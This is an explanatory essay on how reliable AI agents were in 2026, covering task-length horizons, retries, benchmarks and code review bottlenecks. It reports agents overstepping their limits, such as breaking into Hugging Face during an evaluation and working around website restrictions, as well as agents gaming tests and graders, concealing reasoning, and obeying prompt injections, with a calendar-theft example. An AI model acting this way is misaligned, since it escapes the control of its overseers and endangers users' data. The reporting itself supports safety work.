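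Agents are still highly reliable only on short tasks. Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, they would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly 40 minutes.

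Agents are quickly becoming more reliable at tasks of a fixed length, but the ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons stays about the same because both grow at similar rates. Ord likewise notes that κ hardly changed as models improved. As agents become dependable at tasks of one length, people start giving them longer tasks that they can't yet do reliably.

A 99% horizon is much harder to estimate than an 80% one. For Mythos Preview, Hamilton's formula gives about two minutes if the curve passes through METR's two horizons, and METR's type of curve gives about four. Ord found a 20-fold difference between the two types when fitted to the full data, and considers all 99% horizons deeply uncertain. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about 28 to 32 months after the 50% horizon did, in late 2028 or early 2029. With a constant hazard, the delay would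 be 22 months.

### Checks, retries and votes

People can get reliable results from an unreliable agent by checking its work and having it try again. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time would then succeed within four attempts 94% of the time.

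In practice, retries help less because some tasks are beyond the agent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so even with more retries it would probably complete no more than about two thirds of them. A different model, new information or a person's advice might help more than another attempt.

Checking work along the way is usually better than checking only at the end. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 100-step task and can redo faulty work once. If it checks only at the end and has to redo the whole task after a mistake, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it checks after every ten steps and redoes only the faulty block, it succeeds 91% of the time. This is easier in programming, where tests can cover one part of a program at a time, than in something like market analysis, where half-finished work is much harder to test.

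An unreliable check limits what retries can achieve. Suppose a check accepts all good work but also accepts a share f of bad work. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted result is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the tests pass 10% of bad work (f = 0.1), work that passes is correct 91% of the time when the agent succeeds on half its attempts, but only 53% of the time when it succeeds on a tenth of them. Further attempts can't raise these figures, because each one is also another chance for bad work to pass. An agent that has learned to exploit tests gets more bad work past them, which increases f.

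For the same reason, letting an agent judge its own work is risky. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual state of the world with what the user asked for, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. In the restaurant example, the harness could look up the reservation and compare the date, time and number of guests with the user's request. The Princeton results on GAIA support this advice, since an agent that can't tell its failures from its successes can't reliably decide when to retry.

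Voting among several answers needs no separate check. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting makes an agent worse at questions it usually gets wrong, and it helps little if all five answers share a misunderstanding. It is also hard to apply to long work, because five agents may write five different programs that all work, or that all fail in different ways. When Sinha and colleagues combined several outputs from a smaller model on their running-total task, the results did not match the improvement from a larger model.

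### When is a 50% success rate enough?

A 50% success rate can be very useful if checking is cheap and a failed attempt does no harm. On average, someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts. If each attempt takes v hours of a person's time to check, the total is

v / p

hours, plus the cost of running the agent. Take a program that would take a developer eight hours to write. If an agent succeeds half the time and checking takes 20 minutes, the developer spends an average of 40 minutes. If checking takes five hours, because the developer has to understand every line, the average is ten hours and it would be quicker to write the program by hand.

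Repeated attempts work especially well for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can reject a thousand failures without taking up anyone's time. They work badly for research ideas if each check requires a month-long experiment. In these cases, the length of the agent's task matters less than the time it takes to check the result.

The calculation doesn't apply when a failed attempt causes irreversible harm. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't try again, and one that sends 1,000 payments with 99% reliability gets about ten wrong. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. An average success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. Ten payments that are each a penny short do far less harm than one that sends a company's entire balance to a stranger.

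The harness can often postpone the irreversible step. An agent can write an email without sending it, change a copy of a database, or prepare a list of payments for someone to approve. A 50% success rate may then be acceptable for the preparation, if whoever approves it checks it carefully. Careful checking gets harder as the work gets longer. An accountant can check ten payments in a few minutes, but checking 10,000 might take weeks, and after the first few hundred correct ones the accountant may stop looking closely.

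## What goes wrong when agents do real work?

Agents often hand in work that looks finished but that a client or employer would reject. In July 2026, the best agent tested on a set of freelance projects did 15.8% of them well enough for a client to accept. Newer agents score about 30% to 75% on office tasks whose results a program can check. Where agents already produce a lot of usable work, as in programming, the bottleneck becomes the people who have to review it, combine it and find a use for it. Agents also sometimes go beyond their instructions, and a more capable agent can do more harm when it does.

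### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a client's instructions, the files for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

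In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The ranking on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so the best current agent probably scores above 15.8%.

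Some of the improvement came from the harness. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent played a demanding client and sent Fable 5's work back until it approved the result. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. The real cost was lower because most projects stayed under the cap.

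Mazeika and colleagues also recorded why evaluators rejected the work in 2025. They found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies between files in 15%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next.

A project from the 2026 round shows a more subtle failure. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wanted a new plan with dimensions, some furniture options, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model from the measurements and produce the pictures from it, so that the room shown fits the building. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen block without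 surface textures. A client who relied on the picture might order a bath that does not fit, and a builder could not work from the model. Fable 5's plan and model were better, but a client would still not have accepted them.

The fake picture also shows a problem with using one AI to check another's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice their figure. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice that the bathroom picture was fake, and agents do that kind of work badly.

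On these projects, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the work took people longer, probably because the projects vary so much in kind. Agents can't transcribe a piece of music well, even though this may take a professional little time. Yet they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore can't be used to predict when agents will be able to do most freelance work.

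### Office tasks

Agents do better on tasks whose results a program can check. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests them on jobs like those that companies automate with software from Zapier, where both authors work. An agent might have to update a customer's record, answer an email and add a meeting to a calendar. It has to work out how to operate each application, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. The current public version has 600 tasks in areas such as finance, sales and human resources, according to *AssetForge* (2026). An agent gets credit for a task only if all the right data end up in the right places, so it gets none if it corrects the record but invites the wrong person to the meeting.

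The best models scored below 10% on AutomationBench in April 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 desktop computer tasks, with the median task taking a person about 1.6 hours. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks now involve several applications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Fable 5.1 scored 72.9% in Journal du Net's comparison.

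These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the test is scored. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes scoring *OSWorld 2.0* either by counting only perfect results or by averaging partial scores. An agent that fills in nine of ten fields on a tax form might get most of the credit under the second method, even though the form is still wrong.

The difference is especially large on Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks that over 250 professionals helped create. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that the agent works with real software and a grader compares the files it produces with hidden reference files. In June, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that common combinations of model and harness fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6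 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. But the leaderboard gives partial credit and includes easier tasks, which may explain most of the apparent jump from 1% to 59%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this partial-credit measure and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If OpenAI used the September result as its baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about 64.5%. IBTimes UK also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts.

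Epoch AI tested agents on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An employer can rarely use work that meets only two thirds of its requirements, because someone has to find what is missing and supply it.

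Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that agents can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained. Someone has already decided what the client needs, written it down and collected the files. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out teamwork and projects in which the freelancer has to talk to the client, so no task requires an agent to, for example, redesign a bathroom after a client mentions halfway through the project that their mother is moving in.

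### More code than software

In programming, agents do produce a lot of usable work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Developers there submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that another developer normally reviews before they become part of the main version. The number of pull requests per developer did double, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

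This is evidence that faster coding need not mean worse code, but both measures have weaknesses. Developers told to double their output can split one change into two. Counting reverts misses faults that nobody has noticed, and people may notice fewer when they have twice as much to review.

Suppose a team makes 50 pull requests a week and each takes half an hour to review, or 25 hours in total. If agents double the number of pull requests, reviewing takes 50 hours, more than one person's full working week. The team can then spend less time reviewing each change, let more changes wait, or take developers off other work to review them.

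In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of which AI tools they used, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not. Autocomplete tools increased commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. The total increase was 140% with coding agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study.

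Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps in the chain that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not at all easily. A standard formula shows what that implies. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted coding and H the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important, output is

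Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of coding would raise it by only 26%. Under Amdahl's law, with coding as half of the work, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise output by 47%, and unlimited speed would double it. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how coding can nearly triple while releases rise by less than a third.

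Review is one of the weak links, and integration, which means making new code work with the rest of a program, is another. An agent might write a payment page in an hour, but the company still has to connect it to the accounting system, test it with the bank, check that it complies with the law and train customer service staff. Several of these steps depend on people outside the team, who may not have faster tools.

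Even after software is finished, demand can limit how much it is used. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. Someone with a good calendar app has little reason to install a second one. The study dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest agents. Better agents could do more of the testing and integration, but they can't give people more time to use apps.

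### How closely do people supervise agents?

Researchers can measure some of the supervision from public code records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in more than 2,000 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. The real share is higher, because many developers use AI without leaving a trace.

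The researchers found that a person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, it was below 30%.

Agents may not have caused all of this difference. The people who became fleet operators already worked with less supervision than others in early 2024, when their review rate was only about 50%. The eight-point gap also disappears when contributors are suitably weighted, which suggests that a few very active people produced it. But the fleet operators' own review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%, most likely because they now produce more code than their colleagues can read.

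Some of the harm falls on people who did not choose to use agents. Volunteers maintain many widely used software projects, and Scientific American reports that some of these projects receive more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their main developers' time. A volunteer may need an hour to find out that a submission doesn't work, even though someone with an agent can now produce one in minutes.

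### Going beyond instructions

An agent that completes a task but breaks a rule has also failed, because reliability includes following instructions. If a company tells an agent to collect prices from its suppliers' websites without logging in, and the agent logs in with a password it found in a file, a test that checks only the list of prices would count this as a success. AI companies reported many failures of this kind in 2026.

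In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI paused development after the breach, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

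Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. During evaluations and the company's own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

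OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters also said the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

The number of published cases does not show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents attempted, and the companies can report only what they noticed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that does give a rate. In it, a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

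This is a large improvement, but a score of zero can't show that the true rate is zero. If a model passes all of 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. A model may also behave differently in situations that the test doesn't include. The good result didn't automatically carry over to later models either, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, as very intelligent but poor at understanding what the user wants, and likely to drift beyond the task. This is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users' reports.

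A more capable agent can do more harm in this way because it is better at getting past restrictions. When a weak agent can't open a file, it usually gives up, while a strong one looks for another copy, a different account or a fault in the system. The same behavior makes the strong agent useful when the obstacle is an ordinary technical problem. Training may strengthen the habit if tests score only the result, because an attempt that gets around a restriction then scores as high as one that finds a permitted route, and higher than one that stops to ask.

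Better behaviour may not make up for greater capability. Suppose a weak agent tries to get past 20% of the restrictions it meets and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, so it gets past 1% of the restrictions. A stronger agent that tries half as often but succeeds half the time gets past 5%. The stronger agent may also have access to more important systems, because its owner trusts it with more work.

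Companies can limit what the harness lets an agent do, so that they rely less on its obedience. An agent without a password can't log in, however it interprets its instructions. But a very capable agent may find gaps in the harness, and every limit makes the agent less useful. Supervisors can also read the agent's reasoning for signs that it is about to break a rule, but this is becoming less reliable. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that more capable models are better at concealing their reasoning and sometimes solve problems without writing any of it down.

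### Misled by what they read

An agent can also break its owner's rules because someone else has told it to. Web pages, emails and documents enter the same context as the owner's instructions, and a language model can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read. An agent booking a dinner might open a restaurant's website and find instructions to send the user's calendar to a stranger. A person would ignore them or be alarmed, but the agent might treat them as part of the task.

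*XYEval* (2026) measured a milder form of this weakness, without an attacker, by adding misleading suggestions to tasks and recording how much agents' scores fell. On τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench, GPT-5.5 fell from 89.1% to 68.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 89.2% to 79.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0% to 75.5%. Across five models on τ²-bench and two coding tests, the suggestions lowered 14 of the 15 scores.

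Deliberate attacks might succeed less often than bad advice, because developers train models to resist them. But an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 63%. The risk is greatest for an agent that reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities makes it much harder to steal the information, but many useful jobs require all three.

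### Slow adoption and its exception

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between new AI methods, products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. The spread is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, staff have to learn new skills, and regulators have to decide what is safe. Their main historical comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors.

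Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this argument. Coding activity nearly tripled, but releases rose far less and app use did not rise. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to wait, because some agents exceed their instructions or obey strangers. They need to know how an agent will fail, as well as how often, before they let it act without approval.

However, the argument is weaker against the claim that agents will do the research that leads to AGI. AI companies adopt agents before anyone else, and can speed up their own research even if no hospital or bank ever uses one. Their staff know how the agents fail, the code belongs to the company, and many mistakes waste only some computing time. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 shows how far one company can move ahead of the wider economy.

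AI companies have these weak links too. People there also have to review code, and the low review rates among fleet operators come from organisations that work on AI. A laboratory in a hurry can speed up research by reviewing less code, which regulators would probably not allow a bank to do. But more of the code behind the next model would then go unread.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that much of the knowledge people use at work is not written down, and that developers can obtain some of it only by deploying AI in real organisations. A laboratory full of agents could therefore quickly produce agents that are better at programming and mathematics, because it can test their work on its own computers. But to produce an agent that could manage a hospital ward, the laboratory would need to learn from real wards, at a pace set by the hospitals.

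## Which abilities do sceptics say agents lack?

Sceptics most often say that agents lack judgment where nobody can quickly check the answer, can't learn on the job, don't understand how the physical world works, and depend on conventional software for their best results. Agents' judgment improved in 2026 but is still weak, and they learn little that lasts from their own work. Whether they understand the physical world is harder to settle, and it matters less for office work than for robots. Their dependence on conventional software is a stronger argument against relying on ever larger models than against agents, which include such software by definition.

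### Judgment where success is hard to check

As Lee notes, most AI benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear results. In work that takes weeks, goals are more likely to change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good. The abilities researchers can measure may therefore increasingly differ from those they care about.

METR tested agents' judgment in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is hard to automate because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model could pass without having it. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

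Accounts of the design test seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Yet METR itself describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, for example by competently measuring something that METR can already measure. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

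*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures for how well models rate arguments. Its dataset contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts and models both rated each argument. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

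These ratings make up 60% of the index. Another 20% measures consistency, such as whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, which is always a mistake. The last 20% consists of questions on decision theory. The highest realistic score is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. It must have scored at least 56 for judging arguments, even if it got full marks on the other two parts. Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues' rough forecast is that models will approach the ceiling on judging arguments in about August 2027. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so the score partly measures agreement with that researcher's taste. Recognising a good argument may also be easier than thinking of one.

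### Why training helps less here

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. Suppose a company wants to train a model to choose research directions, and each choice takes six months to prove good or bad. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 choices would require 8,000 six-month projects. The company could instead score the attempts immediately, but if all eight in a group are equally bad, each score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them.

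A company can also use another model as the judge, and a mediocre judge is better than none. Suppose its ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and quality follows a bell curve. On average, the attempt it rates highest out of eight will then be 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 1.42 for a perfect judge. But training also rewards attempts that the judge overrates, so the correlation falls as the model learns to produce them. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

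One reply is that a task may look impossible to score only because models are still so bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two programs, one of them lying, argue about which digit an image shows by taking turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. Each model had three attempts, and a correct version had to meet 14 requirements.

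Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so confused that a checking program would have had nothing to grade. Some later ones contained a single subtle error, such as a missing minus sign that turned the liar into a helper. METR's staff would likewise have missed the improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" if they had recorded only whether an evaluation was useful.

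This is a good argument against treating repeated failure as a lack of progress. It is weaker evidence that judgment can be trained, because the author already knew the right answer and could divide it into 14 parts, which nobody can do for an untried research direction.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

The shortage of scores would matter less if training on code and mathematics also improved judgment. The evidence suggests that some skill carries over, but most does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes agents that could re-create complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. The agents were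 significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating what an opponent would do.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides evidence both for and against the sceptics. Scores have risen steadily, which shows that models are getting better at tasks that have no right answer a program can check. But Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the index than Opus 5, even though it beat Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks. If general skill carried over fully, the same model should have led on both the index and those benchmarks.

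How easily a task can be checked doesn't fully explain how well agents do it either. Code for running finished models is easier to test than many kinds of research, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at writing it less often than at monitoring or launching training runs. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple properties of tasks explain where agents do best and found little support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the data and the method.

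Naam offers the most direct comparison of benchmark scores with real work. At 80% reliability, the scores predict task lengths 33 times those OpenAI's agents manage in practice and 41 times those Google's manage. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the testers whose times METR used. If that explains a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains to be explained by unclear instructions, missing context and poor judgment.

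A blind trial could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would choose which evaluations or experiments to carry out without knowing who had designed them. The agents would pass only if researchers picked their designs as often as those of experienced colleagues, and if the agents' developers had not trained them on the same researchers' preferences.

### Learning on the job

The notes that a harness stores for an agent don't change the model. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same after a year of work as before it, so if someone deletes the notes, the agent loses what it learned from that work. Notes work well for a fact that fits in a sentence, such as a guest's nut allergy, but less well for a skill, such as noticing from the tone of an email that a client is about to cancel.

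In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models can't improve with feedback as an employee would. Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get them to help produce the podcast, and found them fairly good at the start but unable to get better. Patel compares current agents to a series of saxophone students who each make one attempt and leave, while the teacher writes instructions for the next student based on what went wrong. Patel's point is that no student will play well after only reading instructions, however good they become.

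Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agreed in an interview with Patel in October 2025. Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to make agents work like employees, partly because they can't remember what people tell them. He compared a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of everything it read in training, and its context to working memory. People seem to move the important parts of a day into long-term memory, perhaps during sleep, but models have no equivalent process.

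Patel put numbers on the difference. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters in one version, and it learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, that is

70 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

for every token of training text. When the same model reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. This helps explain why a model can quote a document in front of it but only vaguely recall one from its training. It also shows how expensive it would be to keep a whole career in the context.

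Karpathy soon changed part of this assessment. In early 2026 he wrote that agents had gone from doing about 20% of his coding in November to about 80% in December. In February he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. He added that they still needed a person's direction, judgment and taste, and did best on well-specified tasks with tests. He had been too pessimistic about programming, but the agents had improved without gaining the lasting memory he had said they lacked.

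This supports the main reply to Patel, that agents may not need to learn as people do. Dario Amodei argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel that broad training plus a long context might be enough, since a model can take in a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. Agents can learn a good deal within one task. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when an adapter preserved its reasoning between calls. Every leading model had scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. But a game is short, and its rules don't change. Two years of work with the same colleagues would produce far more than a million tokens, with much of the important information scattered thinly through them.

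Updating a model's parameters while it works is possible but tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and train on it. They used reinforcement learning to reward material that helped the model answer questions later without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

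In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues reduced the damage by giving a model a large bank of memory slots and updating only the few that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change every parameter. Both experiments taught small models facts from text, and neither tested whether an agent could get better at a job by doing it.

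A company can also collect records of its agents' work and train the next model on them every few months, which may be enough for the builder claim. Retraining is a poor substitute for an employee who learns a firm's habits within a week, but it gives the lessons to every copy of the new model, an advantage that people lack. Patel expects agents to become enormously capable once each copy can learn on the job and share what it learns.

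Researchers could test this objection by giving an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months, without letting the agent's developers retrain it on that job. If the agent improved as much as the employee and kept its old skills, the objection would no longer hold.

### A model of how the world works

Yann LeCun objects that language models learn mostly from descriptions of the world. He thinks a general intelligence needs a world model so that it can compare plans before acting. Such a model predicts what will happen next from the present situation and a possible action. For example, a person about to move a full cup can imagine it tipping and choose a slower movement.

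LeCun supports this by comparing how much data language models and children take in. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large language model learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old had been awake for 16,000 hours and had taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children who are blind from birth also learn how the world works.

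LeCun proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts a summary of what comes next. An encoder E turns the present scene x and the later scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the later list from the earlier one and the action a. Training reduces the error

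‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖.

The encoder could make this error zero by turning every scene into the same list, so the designers have to prevent that. To plan, the system tries many action sequences in the predictor and chooses the one that should end closest to a picture of the goal.

The approach has worked on simple robot tasks. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The model could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data, picking up unfamiliar objects and moving them with success rates of 65% to 80%. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it doesn't yet show whether the approach would work on the long projects for which people use agents. LeCun later left Meta and founded a company to develop world models further.

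Language models may also form world models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the altered board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), however, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network that gave almost perfect directions for taxis in Manhattan, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

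Agents now make mistakes like those of the taxi network. In the bathroom project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture of a room but a misshapen 3D model of the building. This suggests that the objection applies to some office work as well as to robots, though poor skill with 3D software could also explain the failure. The problem would hardly affect an agent that writes contracts, and an AI company could probably automate much of its research without solving it.

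An agent built on a language model would be evidence against LeCun's view if it could enter an unfamiliar kitchen, predict the results of actions it had never read about, and cook a meal with as little practice as a person needs. Success in a simulated kitchen would be partial evidence, but only if the simulator's rules were not in the training data.

### Dependence on symbolic tools

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. A code interpreter is a symbolic system because it executes each instruction exactly, whereas a language model estimates which text is likely to come next. In May 2026 Marcus wrote that much of the recent progress in agents had probably come from code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses rather than from larger models. He considers this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines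 neural networks with symbolic systems. He also expects these methods to work best in programming and mathematics, where formal checks are available, so rapid progress there is weak evidence of general intelligence.

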